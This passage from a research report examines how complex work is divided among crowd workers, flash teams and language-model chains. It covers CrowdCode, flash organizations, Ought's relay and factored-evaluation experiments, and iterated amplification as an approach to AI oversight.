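| Minutes to first finished task | 164 | 44 |
| Correct behaviours | 5.28 | 29.5 |
| Correct behaviours per person | 5.28 | 4.2 |
| Lines of program code | 115 | 275 |
| Lines of tests | 0.4 | 775 |
| Code quality, out of 5 | 3.3 | 3.7 |

Developers in the crowds finished their first task 3.7 times as fast, but that task was much smaller. The average first microtask had seven lines of code, including tests, while the first ordinary task had 51. The time to the first line is a fairer measure of how quickly people could start, and by that measure the crowds were only 25% faster.

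Some of that gain probably came from the ready-made programming environment. The lone developers had to download, set up and learn a 2,035-line project, while the crowds began with everything installed. A company could provide such an environment without splitting the work into microtasks.

The crowds completed about 5.6 times as many behaviours as the lone developers with seven times as many people, so each person was about 20% less productive. (The paper gives 5.76 times and a 25% loss, apparently because it used rounded figures.) Seven people working at the lone developers' pace, with no overlap, would have completed 37 behaviours. The crowds' output is impressive for people who were new to the project and could see only one function at a time.

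The experiment didn't include seven developers working together in the ordinary way, so it can't show whether microtasks are better than normal teamwork. The short session also favoured the crowds, since the average lone developer needed most of the session to finish one task. On a longer project, lone developers would have more time to benefit from what they learned about the code. The crowd's developers would presumably get faster too, but they would still have to keep reading functions that other people had changed. Each crowd developer worked on about 32 microtasks, and only 54% of the code the crowds submitted survived to the end.

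Four experienced developers rated the code's quality without knowing how it had been produced. They scored the crowds' code higher, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.09), and the comparison is weak because there were only two crowds. Still, it gives no sign that microtasks made the code worse. The reviews and required tests may have helped, since only one of the lone developers wrote any tests.

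### Who designed the program

In all these studies, the researchers acted as the requester and did the high-level design, choosing the main functions and data types before the crowd started. LaToza and colleagues explain that good data types require an understanding of the whole program, which no worker had. If the crowd kept changing the data types, every function and test that used them might also need to change.

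Workers did divide some of the design. In the checkers study, they turned two requested functions into 16. In the drawing study, each group started with four and added an average of seven. For the to-do list, however, the researchers specified 12 functions and the crowd added only one. Some of the descriptions gave the exact date format and error message to use. The 27 correct behaviours are therefore evidence that a crowd can carry out a detailed design, but not much evidence about whether it could have produced one.

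The behaviour-driven system also returned some decisions to the requester. Workers could no longer add a necessary input that a function lacked and have the system notify everyone affected. Instead, they had to report the problem, and work on that function stopped until the requester fixed it.

Saito, Iimura and colleagues' *Can Microtask Programming Work in Industry?* (2020) describes an industrial trial in which workers started contributing within two hours and built a small program with few defects, though motivation was a problem. Aghayi and LaToza report that a designer and an engineer first spent two weeks analysing the requirements and preparing the design. Six workers then took four weeks to build the program. The controlled experiment's productivity figures leave out this kind of preparation.

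In 2014, LaToza and colleagues suggested that a crowd might also divide up design work, with each worker making one decision and seeing only the other decisions it depended on. Other researchers have tried splitting design into microtasks, but Aghayi and LaToza note that nobody had connected those methods to microtask programming. Design would be harder to check than code because a unit test can show within seconds that a function returns the wrong answer, while a poor choice of data types may become obvious only after workers have written many functions that use them.

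## Flash teams, flash organizations and the case against fixed workflows

CrowdCode's workers knew how to program, but each spent only a few minutes at a time on one function, within a design the researchers had chosen. In 2014, a Stanford University group that included Michael Bernstein, who had led the work on Soylent, tried giving hired experts whole stages of a project instead. In an interview for *Flash Teams as the Future of Work* (Valentine, Bernstein and colleagues, 2025), Bernstein recalls being frustrated that everyone seemed to equate crowdsourcing with microtasks. He thought microtasks were often less interesting for workers than they could be and limited what a crowd could do.

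For *Expert Crowdsourcing with Flash Teams*, Retelny, Robaszkiewicz and colleagues hired people from oDesk, an online market now called Upwork. Workers there listed their skills, set their own hourly wages and had public ratings, so a requester knew much more about them than about an anonymous Mechanical Turk worker. Soylent had paid several strangers to rewrite the same phrase because any one of them might do it badly. Retelny's group instead chose people with good records and different skills, and trusted each to do a different job.

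### A project as a chain of blocks

A flash team works through a series of blocks. Each block is a task for one or more experts and usually takes a few hours. The requester specifies the skills, input, output and target time, and makes one person responsible for finishing the block. In the main example, a team turns a rough drawing of an app, of the kind someone might make on a napkin, into working software:

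| Block | Expert | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mockup | Interface designer | Napkin sketch | Simple drawings of the screens |
| Expert review | Usability researcher | Mockup | List of design problems |
| Revised mockup | Interface designer | Mockup and list of problems | Improved mockup |
| Prototype | Web developer | Improved mockup | Working web app |
| User study | Usability researcher | Web app | Report on tests with at least three users |
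| Revised prototype | Web developer | Web app and report | Improved web app |

The group's software, Foundry, displays the blocks on a timeline. When an expert finishes a block and uploads the result, Foundry notifies whoever is next. If a block runs late, Foundry prompts for a new estimate and reschedules the later blocks. Everyone can see the whole timeline and use a shared chat.

A block can also start before the previous one is complete, which Retelny and colleagues call pipelining. For example, the usability researcher can report each design problem immediately, so the designer can start fixing it while the researcher looks for more. A problem found later may require undoing an earlier fix, but pipelining also gets the two experts to talk during the work, which reduces the risk of misunderstandings.

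The group tried the workflow on three ideas from student projects. The first team did one block at a time and took 31.5 hours, at a cost of $744. The second used pipelining and up to three developers, and took 18 hours of active work at a cost of $1,270. At that team's median wage, $1,270 pays for about 44 hours of work, so the team apparently saved time by having several people work at once. The apps also differed, so the times are only roughly comparable.

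Foundry could also assemble a team from blocks that earlier requesters had written. A planning program searched for the shortest chain of blocks that led from the requester's starting material to the desired result. In one example, someone with only a photograph wants to appear as a video game character. The program combines a costume designer's block from a theatre project, an illustrator's block from an e-book and a 3D modeller's block from a product design.

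This is a step toward automatic decomposition, but the program only checks that the labels on inputs and outputs match. The requester still has to judge whether a drawing made for an e-book would show the modeller the back of the costume. The method also depends on people having already written useful blocks.

### Three teams with a plan and three without

To test the approach, Retelny and colleagues randomly assigned 22 experts to six teams. Each team had to turn the same sketch into a party-planning app within 13 hours, following the usual user-centred design process. Three teams received the workflow. The other three had the same chat and shared folder, but were given the job as one long task and had to organize it themselves.

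| | With the workflow | Self-managed |
|---|---|---|
| Hours worked by each team, all members combined | 11:02, 13:52, 14:13 | 14:30, 29:20, 27:30 |
| Average hours worked | 13:02 | 23:47 |
| Time from start to finish | 17:16, 24:10, 23:51 | 37:03, 12:24, 37:01 |
| Average cost | $264 | $455 |

The teams with the workflow worked 45% fewer hours, which the paper rounds to half the work time. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.05), but this is the lowest p-value possible for the test with so few teams. Only one of the 20 ways to divide six teams into two groups of three puts the three fastest teams in the workflow group. The slowest workflow team was only 17 minutes faster than the fastest self-managed team. If those two had swapped places, p would have been 0.10.

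Much of the extra work in the self-managed teams came from what Retelny and colleagues call "busy waiting", in which people invented things to do while they waited for someone else. The self-managed teams spent 2.4 times as long on interface design but only 1.4 times as long on development. They were also paid by the hour, so they had little reason to stop.

The 13-hour limit may have affected the result too. If people took it to mean 13 hours from start to finish, a team of three could reasonably put up to 39 hours of work into the app. Only one of the six teams finished within 13 hours of starting. It was self-managed and also the most expensive, at $613.

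The self-managed teams sometimes tested the wrong thing, such as when they ran user tests on the early mockup but never evaluated the finished software. The workflow prevented this because researchers who knew the design process had already put the tests in the right places. The experiment therefore shows the value of giving strangers a good plan. It doesn't show that dividing the work helped, since both groups divided it. A self-managed team with an experienced project manager might have done as well, and Retelny and colleagues suggest making that comparison.

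All six apps were of acceptable quality, but the paper doesn't report scores that would show which group's were better.

### A plan that workers can edit

*Flash Organizations*, by Valentine, Retelny and colleagues, reports that flash teams "kept failing" when the group tried them on more open-ended projects, because nobody could work out all the necessary tasks in advance. The paper doesn't give the number of trials or describe them in detail, but the failures led the group to build a different system, which they presented in 2017.

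A flash organization has a leader, teams, team leads and workers with defined roles. This structure comes from film crews and disaster response teams, whose members can often work together without having met before because they know what each role involves. When someone finishes a task, the person one level above accepts the work or returns it with comments.

Members can also change the organization itself, using a method that programmers use to edit shared code:

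```
Copy:     a member makes a copy of the current plan
Edit:     the member changes its tasks, roles or teams
Propose:  the member sends the changes one level up
Review:   the person there accepts or rejects them
Merge:    Foundry updates the plan and hires for any new roles
```

If a developer wants to extend a task that a team lead has meanwhile deleted, Foundry detects the conflict and leaves it to the reviewer. Other members can discuss proposals in a shared chat channel.

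Foundry could fill a new role in about 14 minutes. It emailed a panel of suitable workers, and the first to respond had ten minutes to read the details and accept. This was possible because everyone on a panel had already done a test task lasting one to three hours. When leaders chose people individually, hiring took a median of 15 hours.

### An ambulance app, a workshop site and a card game

Valentine and colleagues recruited three leaders from outside the research group and gave each a budget and six weeks. A medical student wanted an app for ambulance crews to send details of injured patients to the hospital before arriving. An employee of the consulting firm Accenture wanted a website for planning client workshops. The makers of a storytelling card game wanted the finished cards and, later, an app to record players' stories.

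| Project | Cost | Changes to the plan | By leaders | By team leads | By other workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambulance app | $46,191 | 335 | 7.2% | 92.8% | 0% |
| Workshop site | $36,604 | 118 | 66.9% | 17.9% | 15.3% |
| Card game | $6,650 | 113 | 21.2% | 47.8% | 31.0% |

Across the three projects, 93 workers spent 3,261 hours on 639 tasks. The project leaders were satisfied with all three results, which outside experts rated at least average for products of their kind.

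The ambulance app changed considerably during development. Feedback on an early version showed that the app didn't suit the most serious injuries, so the leader sketched new screens and the team leads proposed 15 more tasks. The leader also realized that the app might have to comply with HIPAA, the US medical privacy law. The panels had no expert on it, so he hired a web security engineer in Egypt to learn the rules and put the engineer in touch with a university compliance officer.

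Twelve poets wrote short poems for the card game. Their work was quick and varied, but the leaders then decided that the poems needed a consistent tone, so they hired another poet to review them all and turn them into a coherent set. Unlike CrowdForge's workers, the leaders could see how the pieces read together and add a job that wasn't in the original plan.

The workshop site began with vague requirements, which changed after people at Accenture tried a prototype. The leader hired more developers but risked running out of time and money, so the teams revised their plans and built a less ambitious site. The reviewers' approval is somewhat less impressive in this case because the organization had lowered its target.

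Valentine and colleagues emphasize that workers could propose changes, but most of the changes came from people who supervised others. Across the three projects, team leads made 68.2% of them, leaders 22.4% and other workers 9.4%. (The paper's text swaps the last two figures, but the order here matches its breakdown by project.) Ordinary workers made no changes on the ambulance app, according to the paper's figures. The paper describes a marketer on that project who proposed a new web page, so he presumably counted as a team lead.

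Some workers disliked the constant changes and wanted more careful planning. Others stopped updating the plan while fixing bugs, because it was easier to find and divide the work by talking to each other.

Valentine and colleagues wanted to show that a flash organization could do this kind of work, and three successes are reasonable evidence that it can. But the study had no control group, so it doesn't show that a flash organization works better than a fixed workflow, a small permanent team or an ordinary software company. Bernstein reports in *Research Statement* that Accenture had used the earlier flash teams to make high-quality products at a sixth of the typical cost, but he doesn't explain the calculation.

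### The argument from adaptation

Retelny, Valentine and Bernstein (2018), in *No Workflow Can Ever Be Enough*, argue that fixed workflows are fundamentally unsuited to complex work. Their argument is roughly this:

1. A workflow specifies its tasks and their order before the work begins.
2. On a complex project, people learn things during the work that change what they need to do.
3. Nobody can predict all of these changes, so the original plan will be wrong in some places.
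4. Workers who can't change the plan have to continue with it anyway.

Retelny and colleagues studied 22 workers in six teams that used workflows to build web applications. They examined activity logs, chat messages, survey answers and the work itself, and found that the workflows helped people coordinate but often prevented them from adapting their plans.

According to 1cademy's *Workflows Prevent Workers from Pivoting* (2021), a set of reading notes on the paper, workers sometimes found a better solution but couldn't carry it out. Workflows also encouraged them to focus on their own step instead of the final product, because they could complete each step alone. This is a serious problem for factored cognition, which depends on such steps.

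Case studies are useful for finding out how a workflow hinders a team, because researchers can trace a particular decision through the chat and see what stopped it. They are much less useful for measuring how much the lost opportunities mattered, because a team that could change its plan might have changed it for the worse or spent hours discussing it.

The group's own 2014 controlled experiment complicates the case against fixed workflows, because the self-managed teams were free to adapt yet took longer and left out important tests. Freedom to change the plan evidently isn't enough if nobody has a good plan or the authority to change it. Building the app was also fairly predictable work. Its workflow included a step for fixing any problems found in the user study, so the team could respond to new information without changing the plan.

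A fixed workflow can handle unforeseen problems if the requester knows what kind of worker will be able to fix them. For example, the requester can include a developer to fix a confusing button without knowing in advance which button will confuse users. The workflow breaks down when a problem requires a kind of work that nobody included, such as advice on medical privacy.

Premise 1 also doesn't cover every workflow in this field. Turkomatic's algorithm was fixed, but its workers created the tasks as they went. CrowdCode posted new tasks whenever a function failed a test. A program can therefore stay the same while the plan it produces changes, if one of its steps is to decide what to do next. It is hard to find someone who knows enough to make that decision. Turkomatic's workers often didn't, so the requester had to repair their plans.

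Some proposed remedies would keep the workflow but make it easier to correct. 1cademy's *Supporting Adaptation in Existing Crowdsourcing Platforms* (2021) lists a panic button for workers who think a task needs to change, a way to return work to an earlier stage, and project managers to handle these requests. Requesters could also explain the assumptions behind the workflow so workers can see how their choices affect later steps.

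These remedies might have helped CrowdCode's testers report the wrong data types. They would have done little for the CrowdIA workers who overlooked the terrorist's job at the stock exchange, because workers can use them only when they notice that something is wrong.

### Who can change the division of labour

Flash organizations still decompose work. They divided three projects into 639 tasks with a median length of about three hours, and most workers did only part of one project. They differed from microtask workflows mainly because people could revise the division during the work and knew much more about the project than microtask workers do.

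Workers spent an average of 35 hours each on a project. Leaders often rehired the same people for new tasks so they didn't have to explain everything again. The leaders stayed for the full six weeks and could see all the work. Flash organizations are therefore weak evidence for factored cognition in its strict form, where each step needs little context. They are also weak evidence against it, because the study didn't compare different amounts of context.

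Salehi, McCabe and colleagues (2016) argue in *Huddler* that complex goals require teams and that teams work better when their members already know each other. Their system tries to bring familiar people back together even when it is hard to predict who will be available. Familiarity is particularly hard to replace with a written summary, since people learn from experience whose estimates they can trust and who will ask when something is unclear.

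Workers may still be able to revise a plan through much smaller tasks. The microtask workers in Kim and colleagues' Mechanical Novel did this, and nobody had to stay with the project between rounds of revision. But their stories were short, whereas no worker could read the thousands of lines of code behind the ambulance app in a few minutes.

For a larger problem, a worker could report an unexpected discovery to the person who assigned the task, who could change the plan or pass the report further up. Flash organizations worked much like this, but their reviewers had often spent days on the project. It isn't clear that someone who saw only a short report could judge whether it justified changing everyone else's work. The worker also has to recognize that the discovery matters, and someone asked only to design a box for entering a heart rate might never think about privacy law.

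### The 2025 book

Valentine and Bernstein returned to this work in *Flash Teams: Leading the Future of AI-Enhanced, On-Demand Work*, which MIT Press published in 2025 (Stanford University, 2025). The book uses "flash team" more broadly than their earlier work did. An adapted excerpt, Porchlight Books' *Leading the Future of Work*, describes the group that built the ambulance app as a flash team that could adapt quickly. In 2017, the researchers called the same group a flash organization and contrasted it with flash teams, which had to follow a fixed workflow.

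The argument seems to have stayed the same despite the change of name. In the 2025 interview with Valentine and colleagues, Bernstein says that teams with too much structure kept to their original course and created growing problems for each other. He still thinks that members need to be able to propose changes and that a hierarchy should review them. Without this, he would limit teams to tasks simple enough to plan fully in advance.

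The book mostly adds material on using data and AI to design teams. Valentine explains in McKinsey's *Author Talks* that records of completed tasks can serve as templates for later projects, and that AI can suggest roles and workflows or predict where a team will get stuck. A template could give a new team the same kind of head start as the 2014 workflow, while still letting the team change course. Valentine also says that flash teams are not teams of AI agents, although audiences now tend to assume they are.

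In the same interview, Valentine says common beliefs about organizations, such as those about whether a tall hierarchy is more efficient, are theories that nobody can yet measure rigorously. Similarly, members of flash organizations had expertise, time, a shared chat, the right to propose changes and a leader who knew the goal, but no experiment has separated the effects of these advantages.

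## Ought's relay experiment and the factored cognition hypothesis

In 2018 Ought, a nonprofit research group, began testing how much people could do with far less time and context than members of flash organizations had. Ought (2018) described its approach as dividing the work of answering difficult questions into "small, mostly context-free pieces" that people can supervise without knowing the larger task.

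Ought's *Factored Cognition* explains the idea with a thought experiment. Someone has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, and can delegate up to 100 tasks to equally capable assistants. The assistants also have 15 minutes each, but work so fast that their answers come back at once. Each assistant can also delegate to 100 assistants, and so on. One layer of assistants provides about 25 hours of thought, two layers provide 2,525 hours, and three provide more than a century of full-time work. But each person still has only 15 minutes, so someone who uses all 100 assistants has an average of nine seconds to write each task and read the answer.

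The factored cognition hypothesis is that a structure like this can match, and perhaps exceed, what one able person could do with much more time. It assumes that people can divide a question well before they know the answer, that each piece can include all the context it needs, that someone can combine the answers without redoing the work, and that the process catches most mistakes. In the strict version, a person could do one piece of a hard physics problem without knowing that it involved physics.

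Some questions divide easily. In *What we do and why* (2019), Ought gives the example of estimating how many cells there are in an adult *Paedophryne amauensis*, a frog about eight millimetres long, by dividing the frog's volume by the volume of a cell. With rough measurements, a fuller tree might look like this:

```
How many cells are in the frog?                      → about 6 million
    What is the frog's volume?                       → about 50 mm³
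        How long, wide and deep is its body?         → 8, 4 and 3 mm
        What is the volume of an oval that size?     → about 50 mm³
    What is the volume of one of its cells?          → about 0.000008 mm³
        How wide is a typical cell?                  → about 0.02 mm
        What is the volume of a cube that wide?      → 0.000008 mm³
    What is the first volume divided by the second?  → about 6 million
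```

The person who measures the frog doesn't need to know why anyone wants its volume, and a checker can inspect each line separately. Even here, a missing word can cause a large error. If the question about cell width doesn't mention frogs, someone might look up a human cell half as wide, and the final answer would be eight times too high.

### Supervising work that nobody can judge whole

Ought was interested in this because of AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. Developers often train a system by having people demonstrate or rate answers, which stops working when nobody can tell whether an answer is good. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, give the examples of setting economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network. They proposed a training method called iterated amplification:

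```
1. A person receives a question and asks the current model several subquestions.
2. The person combines the model's answers into an answer to the whole question.
3. The model learns to give that answer directly.
4. The person repeats the process with the improved model.
```

If a person with several copies of the model does slightly better than the model alone, each round gives the model something better to imitate. The person only needs to divide questions and combine answers, so a weak overseer might be able to train a system that is stronger overall.

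The trained model answers directly, without running the tree of subquestions, so a very slow way of dividing work could still be useful for training. Unreliable answers are a bigger problem, because the model would learn the mistakes too.

Christiano and colleagues tried the method on five artificial tasks, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The model learned almost as quickly as one trained on the correct answers. However, a hand-written program divided the tasks, and the researchers state that their experiments provide no evidence on whether people can decompose interesting real-world tasks, which is the question Ought took up.

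### Ten minutes on someone else's puzzle

From September to November 2018, Ben Goldhaber ran an experiment called Relay for Ought. Programmers worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website of mathematical problems that people usually solve by writing a short program. One puzzle is to find the number of ways to write 100 as a sum of at least two positive whole numbers. The website checks answers automatically, so nobody had to judge whether a relay had succeeded.

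The first player received the puzzle, a shared document for notes, and a code editor. After ten minutes the player had to stop, and the notes and code went to someone who had seen none of the earlier work. Ought didn't tell players how to divide a puzzle, because it wanted to see which strategies they would come up with.

Ought reported at the end of the year that 98 people had signed up and made 281 attempts at 40 puzzles. They solved four of the puzzles in about 47 hours of work. A later count gives 103 programmers and 48 hours. Ought concluded that people could solve some problems this way, but less efficiently than one person working alone.

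One of these players working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes to solve a puzzle. Dividing the relay's 47 total hours by its four solved puzzles gives almost 12 hours per solution, or roughly 8 to 35 times as long. This comparison is biased against the relay because it includes the time spent on unsolved puzzles. The average puzzle got only seven turns, or 70 minutes, and 15 of the 40 got fewer than five turns. A lone programmer would probably have failed to solve some of these in the same time. Ought didn't run a proper comparison with people working alone, so the real slowdown is unknown.

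Some relays went well. On a puzzle called Prize Strings, three attempts quickly built on one another and reached the right answer. Another puzzle had 13 attempts and ended with an answer that was off by 0.00000001, too inaccurate for the website to accept.

The longest relay had 41 players and still failed. The puzzle was to count the numbers of up to 40 digits that contain every digit from 0 to 9 and whose adjacent digits differ by exactly one. The program tracked which digits a number had used, but one line failed to record the first digit, and nobody found the bug in almost seven hours.

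A small test would probably have exposed the error. The only qualifying number with up to ten digits is 9876543210, and a program that ignored the initial 9 would have found none. CrowdCode's tests could guide workers to a faulty function in a similar way. But a relay player had ten minutes for everything, including understanding the puzzle well enough to think of the test.

### Ten pages of notes

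Players developed some habits to help the next person. They used square brackets and strikethrough to show which notes mattered and which to skip, and on some puzzles they spent whole turns tidying the document. Ought thought three strategies were helpful: restating the puzzle more simply for the next player, writing tests for the separate parts, and keeping a list that showed which tasks were ready to do.

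One player compared the experience to returning to their own project without good notes. Some turns began with a ten-page document and no clear next step, and in a few cases reading everything took the whole ten minutes. The player made the most progress when someone had already defined a self-contained task, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime. Bugs were harder to hand over because finding one often required understanding both the puzzle and the code.

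A critic of factored cognition heard a harsher account second-hand. In it, the notes were mostly useless and people kept repeating each other's work, until someone, usually the same person, ignored the document and solved the whole puzzle in one turn. This can't be typical, since 36 of the 40 puzzles remained unsolved, and it doesn't fit Prize Strings. But if it is true of even two of the four successes, those relays succeeded because an unusually fast programmer took a turn, and dividing the work contributed little.

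### Reasons to discount the crowd

The relay was one small experiment, while crowdsourcing researchers had spent a decade dividing work among strangers. However, crowd work differs in several ways from what Ought had in mind, which weakens the case for treating the crowdsourcing results as the main evidence about factored cognition.

Crowd workers usually earned a few cents per task, and many of Soylent's design choices were defences against laziness. A workflow that fails with such workers might succeed with people who try hard.

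Workers also got almost no training, although expertise seemed to help in Turkomatic and a little practice helped in TaskGenies. Ought wanted a mostly stable group of participants who could become good at dividing questions. Some supporters of iterated amplification go further and imagine a person who follows a detailed manual, written by researchers who have tested many ways of dividing questions. An AI system could use the same trained model for every step, so developers would have to do this preparation only once.

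A manual would help, but it also moves some of the thinking to whoever writes it, as CrowdForge's fixed steps did. If a system succeeds because the manual covers the kind of question it receives, that is weak evidence that it can handle questions the manual's writers didn't foresee.

The crowdsourcing experiments in this report are also much smaller than the process Ought imagines. A CrowdForge article took 36 tasks, whereas two layers of assistants in Ought's thought experiment would involve more than ten thousand people. A process that large could check every step many times, or use hundreds of steps to choose how to divide the question. None of the crowdsourcing experiments comes close to testing what people could do at that scale.

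### Faults that better pay wouldn't fix

Other faults have little to do with wages. The CrowdIA workers who missed the crucial clue may have been conscientious, and a bad outline misleads diligent and lazy writers alike.

Skilled teams run into interdependence too. An engineer who had worked in many teams of about ten people argued that everyone had to keep explaining things to everyone else, because the best solution to a problem with a laser might be to change an algorithm. Someone who received only the laser problem would never suggest changing the algorithm. The engineer doubted that 100 people with a tenth of the time each could finish such a project.

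Ought's later experiments support this side of the argument, since their participants practised and received feedback. In 2019 Ought switched to "factored evaluation", in which people divide up the job of checking an answer instead of producing it. It switched partly because checking is often easier, and partly because producing answers to interesting questions had required extremely large trees.

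A typical question was what a music reviewer thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters of text and had to choose between answers from two experts who had read the whole review, one of whom was trying to mislead. The judge could ask up to six questions, and each answer became a similar contest for a different judge. One tree of questions ran for more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 195 assignments, without producing a final answer. Ought had hoped that good strategies would emerge as people played, but they didn't. Ought also found that participants made mistakes regardless of skill or training.

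The next experiment used smaller arguments about film reviews. An expert made a claim about a review and supported it with subclaims and short quotations, and a second expert chose quotations that might undermine it. Each judge saw only one step of the argument. The method rejected a claim if any of its steps looked weak.

With two-level arguments and the best settings, which Ought (2020) chose after seeing the results, the method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and only one of 25 false ones. This is encouraging, because judges who saw a claim without any evidence did no better than chance. But the judges disagreed widely, and the result depended heavily on how Ought combined their ratings. With another reasonable setting, only 60% of the accepted claims were true, not much better than the 49% of all claims that were true.

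One false claim was that a film featured high-school activists. This seemed to fit the quotations, in which the reviewer called the characters "kids" and "brats". The reviewer meant immature adults, but the clues were spread across the review and the second expert couldn't fit them into a short quotation, so a better-paid judge would have had the same trouble.

In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had a language model divide questions it was unsure about and pass the parts it found hardest to people recruited online. This raised people's accuracy by 25 percentage points on a set of reading questions and by 10 on a set of factual searches. It made no difference on three sets about detecting deception, presumably because the model divided up the topic of a conversation rather than the question of whether someone was being deceptive.

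The participants in this study also saw the model's own answers, and each of the two gains was measured on 30 questions or fewer, so dividing the work may explain only part of the gains. Still, all the participants came from the same online service, so low effort is unlikely to explain the difference between the kinds of question.

### What the relay can settle

The relay's players were volunteers who could program, including staff at OpenAI and Ought. Although they weren't rushing to earn three cents, they lost context, repeated work and built on one another's bugs. These faults can therefore occur without low pay, and crowdsourcing results that depend on them probably also apply to more motivated people.

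The relay is much less informative about skill and training. Ought noted that some players couldn't have solved the puzzles alone, so dividing the work may not have caused some of the failures. Players also needed several attempts to learn that preparing the next turn could be more useful than making progress in their own, and most played only a few times. Nobody had worked out an efficient strategy for them to follow. Puzzles averaged seven turns, so the experiment can't show what a practised group would achieve in a thousand turns.

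The relay experiment also wasn't a strict test of factored cognition, because every player could see the whole puzzle and everyone's notes. It was closer to Little's iterative writing than to a tree of separate questions. Ought tested such trees in the same months with Mosaic, a program that showed each person one question at a time, usually for 90 seconds. Participants from OpenAI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and similar organizations used it mostly on reading questions from the SAT, a US college admissions test. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took at least one to two hours with Mosaic, about 6 to 24 times as long. Ought's tentative view was that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

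Ought's choice of time limit could explain much of the relay's inefficiency. Suppose a puzzle needs 40 minutes of useful work, and each new player needs eight minutes to read the notes. A ten-minute turn leaves two minutes for progress, so the relay takes 20 players and 200 minutes. A 20-minute turn leaves 12 minutes, so four players can finish within 80 minutes. If the reading takes ten minutes, the relay with ten-minute turns never finishes. Ought came to think the 90-second limit in Mosaic had also made the problems harder than necessary, and became more optimistic about limiting how much people could read and write.

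A useful control would have been one programmer solving a puzzle in ten-minute turns, several weeks apart, with only the notes as a reminder. If the programmer had been almost as slow as the relay, the main problem would be the short turns and the notes, but if the programmer had been much faster, it would be passing the work to other people. Ought decided not to continue the relay, so nobody made this comparison.

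## Crowd workflows rebuilt with language models

A thousand ten-minute turns in Ought's relay would have taken people about 167 hours. A program can call a language model a thousand times in a few minutes, so workflows that were too slow or expensive to run with people became practical. Researchers call a series of model calls a language-model chain when the output of one call becomes the input of another. In 2023 some researchers replaced the workers in published crowd workflows with models.

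### Old workflows as homework

*LLMs as Workers in Human-Computational Algorithms?* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2023 course assignment at Carnegie Mellon University. Each student chose one of seven crowd workflows and rebuilt it with text-davinci-003, the most capable model available when the instructor designed the assignment. Students wrote a prompt for each step and a single prompt for the whole job, then compared the two approaches on at least three examples. Three classmates judged whether each rebuild reproduced the original workflow correctly, and the student who built it judged whether it beat the single prompt on most of the examples.

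| Original workflow | Rebuilds | Correct copies | Better than one prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdForge's partition, map and reduce | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| HumorTools, for writing satire | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Little's iterative process | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Cheng's microtasks for sorting | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Soylent's find-fix-verify | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Turkomatic's price-divide-solve | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Labelling who did what in a sentence | 1 | 1 | 1 |
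| Total | 19 | 16 | 10 |

Most students reproduced their workflow, but only about half of the rebuilt workflows beat a single prompt. Students graded their own work on a handful of examples, so that figure is a rough guide at best, and their accounts of what went wrong are more useful. (The paper mentions 20 submissions, but its table has only 19.)

One student used Turkomatic's method to write an essay about the university. The model that merged the pieces accepted conflicting answers and wrote that the mascot was both a Scot and an owl. Wu and colleagues think that people drop redundant or ill-fitting material without being told to, whereas the models of the time kept nearly everything. This slightly overestimates people, since Mechanical Novel's workers also left a contradiction in a story, in which a dead mother hands out peanuts.

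Models also did badly when one prompt contained several requests. One student's Find step covered many kinds of writing problems at once, and the model concentrated on spelling and missed wordy passages. Soylent's lazy workers had also picked the easiest errors, though presumably for a different reason.

The original workflows conveyed some instructions through the interface rather than in words. Soylent's workers marked a passage with the mouse, which gave the program its exact location. A language model had to write the passage out and often reworded it, which made it hard to put the edit back into the text.

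Models were easier to instruct in other ways. Little's workers tended to imitate earlier suggestions, and so did the models in the rebuilt versions. But students could reduce the imitation by asking for ideas that differed from the first set, or by telling the model that the examples were poor and should be avoided. Wu and colleagues doubt that such simple instructions would work on people.

### One prompt against thousands of calls

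A larger study from the same year, *Designing LLM Chains by Adapting Techniques from Crowdsourcing Workflows* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Lam and colleagues, 2023), reviews 107 papers, 68 on crowd workflows and 39 on LLM chains. It sorts the designs by their objectives and by the tactics, or building blocks, they use.

The objectives include how much money and time quality is worth, whether the job has one right answer or is a matter of taste, and whether the workflow is for one job or many. The tactics cover who does the work, how the steps connect, and what each step does (generate, evaluate, improve, focus, partition or merge). Soylent's Find is a focus step, Fix is an improve step and Verify is an evaluate step. Eight strategies come between the objectives and the tactics, such as collecting diverse answers, checking results and giving workers enough context.

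The same categories fit both kinds of paper, but nine of the 39 chain papers used only a simple sequence of steps, compared with one of the 68 crowd papers. Chain builders also used evaluation and improvement steps less often. They may have needed less checking, or they may not yet have learned what crowd researchers already knew.

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then rebuilt three crowd workflows with gpt-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, and compared them with single prompts:

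| Workflow | Average calls | Time for the chain | Time for one prompt | Time for the original crowd |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cascade, for sorting items into categories | 18,898 | 44 minutes | 24 seconds | 43 hours for three collections |
| Soylent, for shortening text | 127 | 1 minute 45 seconds | 9 seconds | 44 minutes to over 8 hours |
| Mechanical Novel, for short stories | 2,398 | 24 minutes | 22 seconds | not reported |

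The chains took far longer than a single prompt but were still far faster than people. Their speed relative to people matters for workflows that create new jobs as they go, because a chain can start another call immediately, whereas flash organizations needed about 14 minutes to fill a role even with a panel of workers ready.

The Cascade chain sorted three lists of 67 to 100 nouns. Single prompts left items out of 84% of their taxonomies and invented 51 items across 129 of them. The chain did neither, because ordinary software kept the list and asked the model about one item at a time. On the three lists, the chain made 14 mistakes in placing items and categories over 64 categories, while the basic single prompt made 11 over 14 categories. Much of the improvement therefore came from better bookkeeping, which is a real advantage of a workflow but doesn't require the model to reason better.

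The team also had to make the steps smaller. Cascade's workers had labelled several tips at a time, but the model would write one label to cover several items, so the chain showed it a single item. Better instructions didn't help when category names came out too broad, but it helped to delete every name that contained "and", "or", a comma or a slash.

The Soylent chain hit target lengths more precisely than single prompts when the text needed only light trimming, but did worse when the text needed severe cuts. On Soylent's original five texts, the crowd made 42 edits to phrases and 12 to whole sentences, while the chain made 12 to phrases and 36 to whole sentences. The chain kept more of the writer's style than a single prompt did. It left some abrupt transitions because it edited each passage separately, but the crowd's version had them too.

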